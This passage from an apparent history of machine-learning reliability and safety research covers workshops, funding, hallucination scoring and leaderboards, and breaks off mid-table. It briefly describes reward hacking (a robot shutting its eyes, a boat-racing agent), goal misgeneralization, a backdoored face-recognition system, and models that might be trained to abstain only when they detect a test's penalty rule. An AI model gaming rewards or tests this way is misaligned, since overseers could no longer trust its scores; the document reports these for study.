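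To estimate errors in the newer test sets, Volkov and colleagues looked at pictures on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer. On ImageNet-A, that answer contradicted the label 14.8% of the time. If the models behave as they do on ordinary ImageNet, at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels are wrong. The set was built from pictures whose labels ResNet-50 failed to predict, which risked including mislabelled pictures that human reviewers then had to catch.

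Deliberate attacks remain a separate and harder problem. *The Geometry of Robustness* also attacked the three models in the table, and the accuracy of all three on the ordinary ImageNet pictures fell to zero.

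## Workshops, research agendas and funding

By the spring of 2016 the main conferences were publishing papers on adversarial examples, but researchers working on calibration and unfamiliar inputs were in separate groups that seldom cited one another. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, invited researchers on all three problems to a one-day workshop. Over the next seven years, researchers in these areas gained regular meetings, two research agendas, new places to publish, and private and public funding. Much of this came after the first successful papers, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to the problems' acceptance.

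### Reliable machine learning in the wild

*CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), the call for papers for the workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had performed well would continue to do so on new or hostile inputs. It cited self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as systems where this mattered. The workshop was held at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. Steinhardt organised it with Percy Liang of Stanford, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI. According to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*, the institute ran three weeks of talks in Berkeley that ended the day before the conference. The workshop's call for papers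 also used the phrase "robust and beneficial" from the colloquium's title.

A second meeting followed at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December 2016. Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016) asked whether a system can handle adversarial inputs, notice that it is poorly calibrated, and recognise "strange" inputs in time to act cautiously. One short document therefore covered all three reliability problems by September 2016. Hendrycks and Gimpel posted their baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs that October, and Guo and colleagues reported in June 2017 that modern networks were overconfident.

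The Barcelona call also included the problem of how a machine could learn what its users value, a standard question in the literature on long-term AI risk. That topic is missing from the official NeurIPS abstract, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, and from ICML's description of the 2017 edition, which has the same title. The organisers may only have been saving space, but as a result the conference programmes described something closer to ordinary engineering.

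The Barcelona call for papers called the subject "reliability engineering" and used the word "safety" only once, about applications such as self-driving cars. The subject was described differently by the sponsors, which were Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, and two Cambridge centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* counts 29 papers "in AI safety" and says the purpose of such workshops is to embed safety in the wider field and provide somewhere to publish.

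### Uncertainty and robustness

A longer-lived series began in 2018 under the name Uncertainty in Deep Learning. Its *Accepted Papers* page lists 26 papers, many on probabilistic methods and only one on adversarial training. Rich Caruana, who had tested the calibration of older methods in 2005, was an invited speaker. Balaji Lakshminarayanan co-organised the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions, according to Berkeley Lab's *Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Dustin Tran and Jasper Snoek (Google Brain)*.

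In 2019 the workshop became Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning and met at ICML in Long Beach on 14 June. ICML (2019) invited papers on out-of-distribution detection, adversarial changes and calibration, and thanked Google and DeepMind for travel awards. Lakshminarayanan organised the workshop with Yixuan Li, who had co-written ODIN; Hendrycks and Dietterich, who had built ImageNet-C; and Justin Gilmer, who had argued that most defence papers studied toy games.

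ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)* lists 140 posters for 2020, and the 2021 edition's *Accepted Papers* page lists 108 papers. The rise from 26 is probably due partly to the workshop's wider subject, the growth of the whole field, and the 2020 meeting being online, which made it easy to add posters.

Some of the 2020 posters became standard references, including AutoAttack, the suite of attacks behind RobustBench, and the study by Taori and colleagues of 204 ImageNet models. The dates suggest that the workshop gave these two papers a second audience rather than launching them. ICML had already accepted AutoAttack for its main conference, held the same week. The study by Taori and colleagues was already under review at NeurIPS, which had closed submissions about six weeks before the workshop and accepted the paper later that year.

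The workshop may have mattered more to papers that didn't clearly fit an established research area. Its 2021 list includes *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, about agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong goal. In its best-known experiment, an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. People worried about advanced AI had discussed failures of this kind for years, and the paper demonstrated one in a small system. It appeared on the same programme as work on calibration and a paper that inferred the properties of black holes. ICML accepted a later version for its main track in 2022, under the title *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

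The same list includes *No True State-of-the-Art?*, a paper on how the ranking of out-of-distribution detectors changes from one dataset to another. It appeared a year before the OpenOOD team tried to make such comparisons more reliable.

In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019) writes that one of the workshop's main goals was to unite researchers who studied near-term safety with those who studied long-term safety. Topics ranged from fairness and worst-case robustness to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. About 100 people attended, according to the Future of Life Institute (2019), which published the report.

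### Two agendas

Two days before the New York workshop, Steinhardt and five co-authors posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The lead authors were Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, both then at Google. The worry behind it was an old one, that a capable machine given a badly chosen goal might do great damage while pursuing it. The paper explained this with a cleaning robot, and divided the ways it might go wrong into five problems:

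- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker.
- Reward hacking: it is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- Safe exploration: it tries out new mopping strategies, but should never try a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distribution shift: it learned to clean offices and now has to work in a factory.

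For each problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments that researchers could run on systems they already had. Readers could agree that a robot should avoid breaking vases, one of the paper's examples, even if they thought superintelligent machines were science fiction.

The fifth problem in *Concrete Problems*, robustness to distributional shift, overlapped with work already under way. The paper gives the example of a speech recogniser that is trained on clean recordings, does badly on noisy ones, and remains confident in its mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel ran tests on noisy speech within months, and their opening paragraph cites *Concrete Problems* for the point that classifiers can be wrong with high confidence. The other problems were harder to measure. There was no benchmark like ImageNet for side effects, and researchers had to start with small artificial grid worlds.

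*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a second agenda five years later. Steinhardt and John Schulman of OpenAI co-wrote both agendas. The new paper had four headings: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (steering what a system tries to do) and external safety (hazards in how people deploy these systems). External safety later became "systemic safety".

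The established topics now came first. In *Unsolved ML safety problems*, a summary of the paper, Hendrycks (2021) put adversarial examples under robustness, and calibration and the detection of anomalous inputs under monitoring. The summary also covered newer concerns, such as a face-recognition system that someone has secretly trained to open the door to anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. Under alignment, Hendrycks described a program that got a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

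This paper classed work on out-of-distribution detection as safety research, so people already doing that work counted as safety researchers. The classification was clever, and it makes it easier for researchers to move from the familiar topics to the unfamiliar ones. But if calibration papers count as safety research, the amount of safety research can rise a good deal without anybody changing what they work on. The number of papers that fit under the headings therefore doesn't show how many people have moved to the unfamiliar topics.

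### New places to publish

In 2021 NeurIPS opened a datasets and benchmarks track with its own review process. Bernard Koch, whose study of dataset use won a best paper award there that year, told AIhub that the track was a "great intervention" and that language researchers already had similar venues. But Koch thought the track would not be enough, and wanted governments and companies to pay for good datasets, including at less famous institutions.

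The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track published RobustBench in its first year and OpenOOD in its second. This gave both projects a recognized publication for work that mainly compared other people's methods fairly. But RobustBench had already been online for a year, and the main tracks of ICLR and ICML had accepted ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, respectively, in 2019, before the NeurIPS track existed. The new track made such papers less risky for authors, though conferences already considered reliability benchmarks respectable.

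Researchers in security and machine learning got their own conference in February 2023, when the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) met in Raleigh, North Carolina. By then there were thousands of papers on adversarial examples.

### Who paid

DARPA, which had pushed the field towards contests in the 1980s, began funding work on the weaknesses of the methods that won such contests. In September 2018 it announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years, most of it unrelated to robustness. In 2019 it started a more specific programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, to develop defences against adversarial attacks and better ways of testing those defences.

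In 2018 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $10 million over five years to a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, led from Pennsylvania State University. In 2023 it opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money. A federal science agency was now funding machine learning research explicitly as safety research, though partly with money from private donors concerned about advanced AI.

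Those donors had been funding the field for some time. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records a grant of $1,111,000 over three years for Steinhardt, by then a professor, to fund students working on robustness, value learning and other topics. A doctoral student in the United States costs roughly $100,000 a year, so the grant would support three or four for the three years.

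Workshops were far cheaper. Open Philanthropy recommended $6,771 for a NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security and $3,000 for an ICLR workshop on security and safety. Funders were still making such grants in June 2025, when ICML received $12,545 for a workshop on technical AI governance, according to Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* (2025). A funder could bring a few dozen specialists together for less than the cost of supporting one student for two months. It is much harder to find out whether the meeting changed anyone's research.

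### A toxic word

In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" were generally toxic words among machine learning researchers. They thought "safety" was becoming more normal through its association with uncertainty, adversarial robustness and reliability, which people considered respectable. They said this assessment rested mainly on Hendrycks's personal experience. They also partly blamed the words' reputation on safety researchers, who they said had complained a lot and contributed few good papers.

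Hendrycks acted on this diagnosis. The introduction to *MLSN #3*, an issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, promises coverage of empirical safety research that will "be palatable to the broader machine learning research community". But Hendrycks was also campaigning for a particular strategy, and the claim that robustness had made safety respectable reflects well on people who had worked on robustness.

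In Imbue's interview *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, Steinhardt traces his interest in machine learning to arguments, around 2011, that AI would transform the world and might be dangerous. He first tried to specify formally what a program ought to do, made little progress, and turned to distribution shift. One of his reasons was that a system can check its predictions about the world against new observations but may get little feedback about what people want, especially if it acts faster than people can follow. A system that has learned people's wishes in familiar situations may therefore go wrong in new ones.

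Before turning to robustness, Steinhardt studied how to reason with limited computing power, and conferences rejected several of his papers from that time. He attributes this to not yet knowing how to explain unusual ideas to reviewers, and doesn't mention hostility to safety. He points out that he had no template to follow, unlike someone who improves a benchmark score. His work in the last two years of his doctorate, on adversarial changes to training and test data, helped him most in getting an academic job.

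Both accounts may be right. The rejections came before Steinhardt's work on robustness, so they are weak evidence of how reviewers reacted to the word "safety". His experience does suggest that reviewers could reject a paper for its form alone.

The conferences' documents also give some reason to doubt that the word "safety" was toxic. ICLR hosted a workshop with "Safe" in its title in 2019. The NeurIPS call for papers listed "AI safety" as an example topic in 2021, next to fairness and privacy. The 2026 call did not name it, though it seems unlikely that the subject was less welcome by then. Engineers had always talked about the safety of cars and surgical equipment without embarrassment, so people probably disliked a narrower meaning of the word, tied to machines that surpass humans.

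In 2022, the NeurIPS ML Safety workshop openly addressed existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Hendrycks, who posted the announcement as Dan H, believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss them. It offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that adequately explained their relevance to these risks. The second prize suggests that the organisers expected few authors to discuss existential risks without a financial incentive.

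The official programme from NeurIPS (2022) also includes a social openly called "ML Safety", run by the researcher David Krueger with Orpheus Lummis and Joshua Clymer. They invited attendees to discuss "concrete threat models" and AI governance, and to meet peers who might have read their papers.

By 2022, out-of-distribution detection did not need such prizes. *Is Out-of-distribution Detection Learnable?* was one of 13 outstanding papers at NeurIPS that year, according to Synced's *NeurIPS 2022 Announces Its Outstanding Main Track Papers* (2022). The paper, which workshop organiser Yixuan Li co-wrote, is a theoretical study of when detection is possible at all.

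### Two per cent

Hendrycks also went through the NeurIPS 2021 papers by hand and judged that about 2% were related to safety, or about 46 of the roughly 2,300 papers accepted that year.

The figure is useful as little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. One person sorted the papers, and he and Woodside published neither a list of them nor the rule for including them. They also wanted the share to exceed 30%, so a low number suited their argument. The result depends heavily on definitions, because reclassifying 23 papers would move it by a percentage point. It might well be higher if it included every paper on calibration, distribution shift or adversarial attacks, and much lower if it included only work on existential risk.

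A single year's count can't show a trend either. Measuring a change in the share would require sorting papers from two years by the same published rule, preferably with a second reader who did not know the first reader's decisions.

### Did the institutions come first?

Most of the earliest main-track papers do not seem to have depended on dedicated workshops or funding. Szegedy and colleagues and then Goodfellow and colleagues had presented adversarial examples at ICLR before Steinhardt's first workshop. In 2017, ICLR accepted the central paper on unfamiliar inputs and ICML accepted the central paper on calibration, two years before the Uncertainty and Robustness workshop series took that name. Steinhardt's June 2016 workshop preceded both papers and may have encouraged people to take up the problems, but there is no sign that either paper depended on it. The December workshop met two months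 after Hendrycks and Gimpel had posted their paper on unfamiliar inputs. According to his biography in *ML Safety*, Hendrycks received his first degree in 2018, so he was an undergraduate when he wrote that paper. His fellowships from the NSF and Open Philanthropy came later.

Demand from self-driving cars and medicine is a rival explanation for the interest, and in 2019 there were signs of it well outside the ICML group. The computer vision conference CVPR held its own workshop, CVF's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Visual Learning* (2019), which included a paper on learning from uncertain labels for chest X-rays. Medical imaging researchers met in Shenzhen for UNSURE (2019) and gave their best paper award to work on how uncertainty carries over from one stage of an analysis to the next. At NeurIPS, a workshop on risk and robustness invited a speaker from Ford, according to its *Call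 for Papers* (2019). These separate communities would probably not have held similar meetings within a year if a few organisers concerned about advanced AI had created the interest by themselves.

Practical need cannot fully explain why this research became accepted. Doctors needed trustworthy probabilities long before 2016, but deep learning researchers had paid little attention. When they started work on the problem, they mostly used ImageNet and CIFAR-10 rather than pictures of roads or tumours. They could convincingly motivate their papers by citing uses in cars and hospitals, but they chose experiments that reviewers already knew how to read.

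The influx of researchers explains much of the growth in the number of papers, since a much larger field produces more work on almost everything. It explains less well why a growing share of papers were about adversarial examples, or why conference organisers with thousands of papers to choose from honoured one on out-of-distribution detection.

The institutions probably mattered most after the first papers had succeeded. Grants paid for students, who need several years of support before they can run a laboratory or review papers. Laboratory heads and capable reviewers were both scarce when broken defences were getting through review. The workshops also introduced goal misgeneralisation to people who had come to hear about calibration. For that problem, unlike the three older ones, the workshop paper came a year before the main-track paper.

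## Language models that guess and leaderboards that reward it

By the time large language models had leaderboards, the main conferences had been accepting papers on calibration for years. The leaderboards' designers could therefore have rewarded models for admitting uncertainty, but most counted right answers instead, as the organisers of the ImageNet competition had done.

### Why a wrong answer costs nothing

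In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, none in the right season. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

A language model first learns to imitate a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage tends to produce errors even if everything in the text is true. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but a person's birthday can't be predicted from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

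Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining errors on how models are graded. Most well-known tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten benchmarks they examined from popular leaderboards, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies out of ten, but its instructions could still lead to an honest "I don't know" scoring lower than an answer that contains hallucinations.

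Under this scoring, guessing is always the better strategy. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while an abstention scores zero. A blind guess at a birthday has a one in 365 chance of being right. A model that guesses at 1,000 unknown birthdays therefore scores about three points on average, while a model that abstains scores none.

The argument so far is arithmetic, but its conclusion also assumes that developers choose training data and methods partly by these scores, and so keep whatever makes a model guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. They give little direct evidence of how developers choose. Three of the four worked at OpenAI and may well have seen developers choose this way, though people who build models also have some incentive to blame the tests.

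*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and rarely abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, even though it made more than three times as many mistakes. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, so a developer can be willing to accept a lower accuracy score, at least for one of its smaller models.

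### Charging for mistakes

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The examiner picks a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points for giving it. This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering beats abstaining only above the threshold.

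| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 50% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −4 | −1 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 75%, someone who guesses at 50% confidence gains one point half the time and loses three the other half, for an average loss of one point. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The top row is ordinary accuracy, where wrong guesses lose no points.

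Penalties of this kind are old. American and Indian university entrance tests have used them, and they work like the reject option in earlier classifiers. Kalai and colleagues' new proposals are to write the penalty into each question, which they call an open rubric, and to use it in benchmarks that people already watch, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of in another hallucination test.

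They tried the idea on SimpleQA in February 2026 with a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table compares accuracy on the ordinary questions with the average score when each question states a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with stated penalty | Score with stated penalty and the check |
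|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the check for all four models, and one who looked at the penalised score would keep it. This is good evidence about the incentive, though it doesn't show what any developer did.

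### Would it cure anything?

Without the check, all four models had negative scores when the stated penalty was 3 or 9. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. They answered too often even though the instructions stated the penalty for a mistake. A penalty gives developers a reason to fix overconfidence, but they still need to find a way to do it.

Developers might also game the threshold by training a model to abstain more when it detects the sentence about penalties, but to keep guessing in ordinary conversation. Testing at several thresholds, as Kalai and colleagues do, catches the crudest versions of this. A model that abstains on everything scores zero throughout, and one that abstains too often loses points when the penalty is zero. But these tests don't show that a model will also abstain appropriately for the nearly all users who never mention a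 threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary questions without a stated rubric are closer to real use.

No single penalty or confidence threshold suits every question, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, while inventing the capacity of a lift could do a lot. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that a test can set an arbitrary threshold and still be fair, since every model sees the threshold and the best strategy is always to answer when confidence exceeds it. That works for an exam, but it leaves open how cautious a model should be when a user asks about the lift.

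OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that improving accuracy won't make the problem disappear, because some questions have no available answer however large the model or good its search tools, and so accuracy will never reach 100%. Bluffing can also still raise a model's score, whatever the official penalty, because many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and these graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. The scheme also has only three categories, and an answer like "probably in the autumn" doesn't fit naturally into any of them, even though it is often the most useful thing to say.

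### Confidence and abstention on the leaderboards

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is one of the best-known tests of language models. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-founded, built it with the company Scale AI. Models give a confidence score with each answer, and the leaderboard lists both accuracy and calibration error, using a measure related to expected calibration error. In mid-2025, most models on the leaderboard had a calibration error above 70%.

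Calibration, one of the three older reliability problems, is therefore measured on a major leaderboard. But accuracy is the main score, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues also point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence has a calibration error of zero, although most users would prefer no answer. People also tend to quote the accuracy scores. For example, the University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* lists the leaders in early 2026 as Gemini 3 Pro Preview (38.3%), GPT-5 (25.3%) and Grok 4 (24.5%).

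The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines several benchmarks into one score. One of them, AA-Omniscience, separates wrong answers from abstentions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% and 58%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right. Out of 100 questions, Gemini answered about 40 wrongly and abstained on about 6, while Claude answered about 33 wrongly and abstained on about 24.

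Which model did better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a one-point penalty, Gemini leads Claude by about 14 points to 10. With a three-point penalty, Claude leads by −56 to −67, and a model that abstained on every question would beat both.

The index kept Humanity's Last Exam and six other established tests, so AA-Omniscience is a small part of it. In May 2026 the website Live in the Future listed GPT-5.5 at the top of the index with a score of 60 and a hallucination rate of 86%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 57, with hallucination rates of 36% and 50%. If those figures are right, a model could lead an index that included a test for guessing even though it guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer.

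### 544 easy questions

A model that gets a question right one day and wrong the next is also unreliable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested for this in *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions that people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote the questions in families of four, an original and three close variants. The final set has 136 families, or 544 questions, and 58% of the questions include an image.

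The team kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and it filtered the variants in a similar way. Four people then attempted each original using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the team dropped the original and its variants if fewer than three people solved it. The scores therefore measure performance on known weak spots, and readers can infer little from them about how often a model fails on everyday requests.

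Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score, which the team calls family pass^4, is the chance that four answers to each of the four questions in a family, drawn at random from the six, are all correct. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right every time and gets the fourth wrong once. It was right on 23 of 24 tries, or 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four answers to the fourth question leave out the wrong one, so the family scores 33%.

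| Model | Right on a single try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
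| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five are right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but average only 86% on the strict score. Part of this drop is built into the measure, because requiring 16 right answers in a row makes small error rates look large. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 70% of the time. It scored 92.4% because it tended to miss the same few questions on every try. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed all six times, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

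Kelly and colleagues used a language model to sort the wrong answers by cause, and it classified 73% of them as misreadings of an image. More reasoning before answering helped far more with text than with images. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. More computation alone may therefore leave most of these errors uncorrected.

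The strict score ranks the 18 models in nearly the same order as accuracy on a single try, with only two adjacent pairs swapped. Like the second ImageNet test set, it shows more about how far the models have to go than about which is best.

The test also gives no credit for doubt. The marker returns only yes or no, and a refusal counts as a failure, so a model that said it couldn't count the mugs reliably would score no better than one that made up a number. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's, but nobody checked how often they hedged when they were right. The team argues that refusals should count as failures because the tasks are basic and harmless, which is reasonable for counting mugs. Tuning a model to this test would still encourage the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe.

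There is also no human score for consistency. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, and each person tried each question once. If they did equally well on the variants and their errors were independent, they would get all four questions in a family right only about 68% of the time, even with one try at each.

Consistency matters more for agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, because one mistake can spoil every step after it. The pass^4 idea comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test for agents that deal with users. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser and others, found that agents' consistency from run to run has improved more slowly than their accuracy. Kelly and colleagues cite this finding but left agents out of their own test so that faults in the tools wouldn't affect the scores.

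### How to climb a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons and found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

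Baidu had used the same trick on ImageNet, but the ImageNet organisers suspended Baidu, whereas the arena's organisers had allowed Meta to do it. Even if Meta's 27 versions had been equally good, the highest-scoring one would have scored about two standard errors above its true level by luck alone.

The large companies also collected more of the visitors' requests and votes. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. In one experiment, increasing the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the arena and had complained to the organisers about how seldom its model appeared. The researchers disclose this and credit the organisers with building something valuable. They want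 the arena to publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

Those reforms would make the ranking fairer, but it still wouldn't test reliability. Voters don't have to check whether an answer is true, so a confident, made-up answer can beat an honest "I don't know".

Researchers seem to know that rankings are unreliable but use them anyway. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists recruited largely through the University of Waterloo. Seven said that companies can tune models to fixed benchmarks, and seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a model. One called a leaderboard "a prior to somehow limit my search space". The paper's conclusion that all eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide seems too strong, because five had known little or nothing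 about such leaderboards before the study.

The three participants who worked on language processing all said that reviewers expect comparisons with the state of the art, while the other five reported no such pressure. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the reviewing habits of the ImageNet years have survived in the field closest to language models. Some participants asked for leaderboards to include failure rates, hallucination rates and confidence intervals, though most wanted the price of using each model.

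### What developers put first

At least one large company now penalises guessing in its own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical document published with the model, includes a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%.

When Google introduced Gemini 3, however, it reported SimpleQA results as accuracy, which was not meant to be the test's headline figure. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and several OpenAI releases also featured tests from the list of ten that give no credit for abstaining. Published accuracies can also change. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had raised some of GPT-6 Astra's scores after launch and was still changing others. Such revisions may only correct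 mistakes, but they make it harder to compare models on launch day, when most people look at the scores.

In a handful of documents from three companies, developers still put accuracy first and report confidence, abstention and consistency further down. Nobody appears to have checked whether a larger set of announcements does the same. Because conferences came to accept this research, leaderboard designers now have calibration scores and hallucination rates to publish, but most of the main leaderboards still don't penalize guessing.

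## What the history suggests about neglected safety problems

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, drawing on how machine learning makes progress, advised turning each neglected safety problem into something the field could measure. Researchers have since developed scores for several of these problems. But a score can measure the wrong thing, and some of the most worrying problems may not fit a fixed test.

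### The case for starting with a metric

Hendrycks and Woodside argue that machine learning researchers are good at improving a number once they have agreed on it, but poor at judging a new idea just by thinking about it. Methods rarely last, while datasets and research communities usually do. Hardly any vision technique from before AlexNet still mattered ten years later, and BERT made most earlier work on language obsolete. Someone worried about AI safety in 2009 could not have guessed which algorithms would matter in 2022, but could have built a dataset or trained students who went on to become professors. Anyone who wants the field to take up a neglected problem should therefore supply a metric, a simple baseline for others to beat, and a small test case that resembles the full problem.

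The history only partly supports the claim about metrics. A metric seems to help a subject grow, but it doesn't have to come first. Research on unfamiliar inputs grew quickly after Hendrycks and Gimpel supplied tasks, a score and a baseline. But calibration and adversarial examples already had measures, and became popular only after researchers showed that admired networks failed. Adversarial robustness then became a large subject years before anyone had a reliable way to score it.

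The claim about datasets is better supported. Researchers were still using ImageNet's validation photographs in 2026, long after AlexNet had stopped being competitive. Datasets can become too easy, though. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the best methods now classify about 99.87% of MNIST's digits correctly. Some methods have also lasted, including Platt scaling, the basis of temperature scaling. As for communities, Carlini and Tramèr broke image defences in 2020 and were examining attacks on chatbots in 2025, so their expertise outlasted the systems they had learned on.

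Much depends on whether the small test case really resembles the full problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the logic as

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

where *M*(*F*) stands for the scores of a set of models *F*, *A* for some further assumptions, and *I* for the conclusion. They recommend stating the conclusion, listing the assumptions it needs, gathering evidence for and against each one, and then narrowing the conclusion to fit. For a safety benchmark, the critical assumption is usually that a model behaves elsewhere as it does in the test.

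### When a safety score measures capability

Hendrycks later co-wrote *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examines one danger of this approach, that scores on safety benchmarks may rise simply because models become more capable. If they do, a company can train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety.

The team collected scores for 27 base models, which have learned only to imitate text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. They combined 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score, choosing the weighted sum on which the models differed most. For chat models, this single number captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 tests. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation.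 When there are no ties, the formula is

*r* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

where *m* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models come first to fifth on capability, and second, first, third, fifth and fourth on safety. Four of them are one place out, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100% and opposite rankings −100%.

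| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
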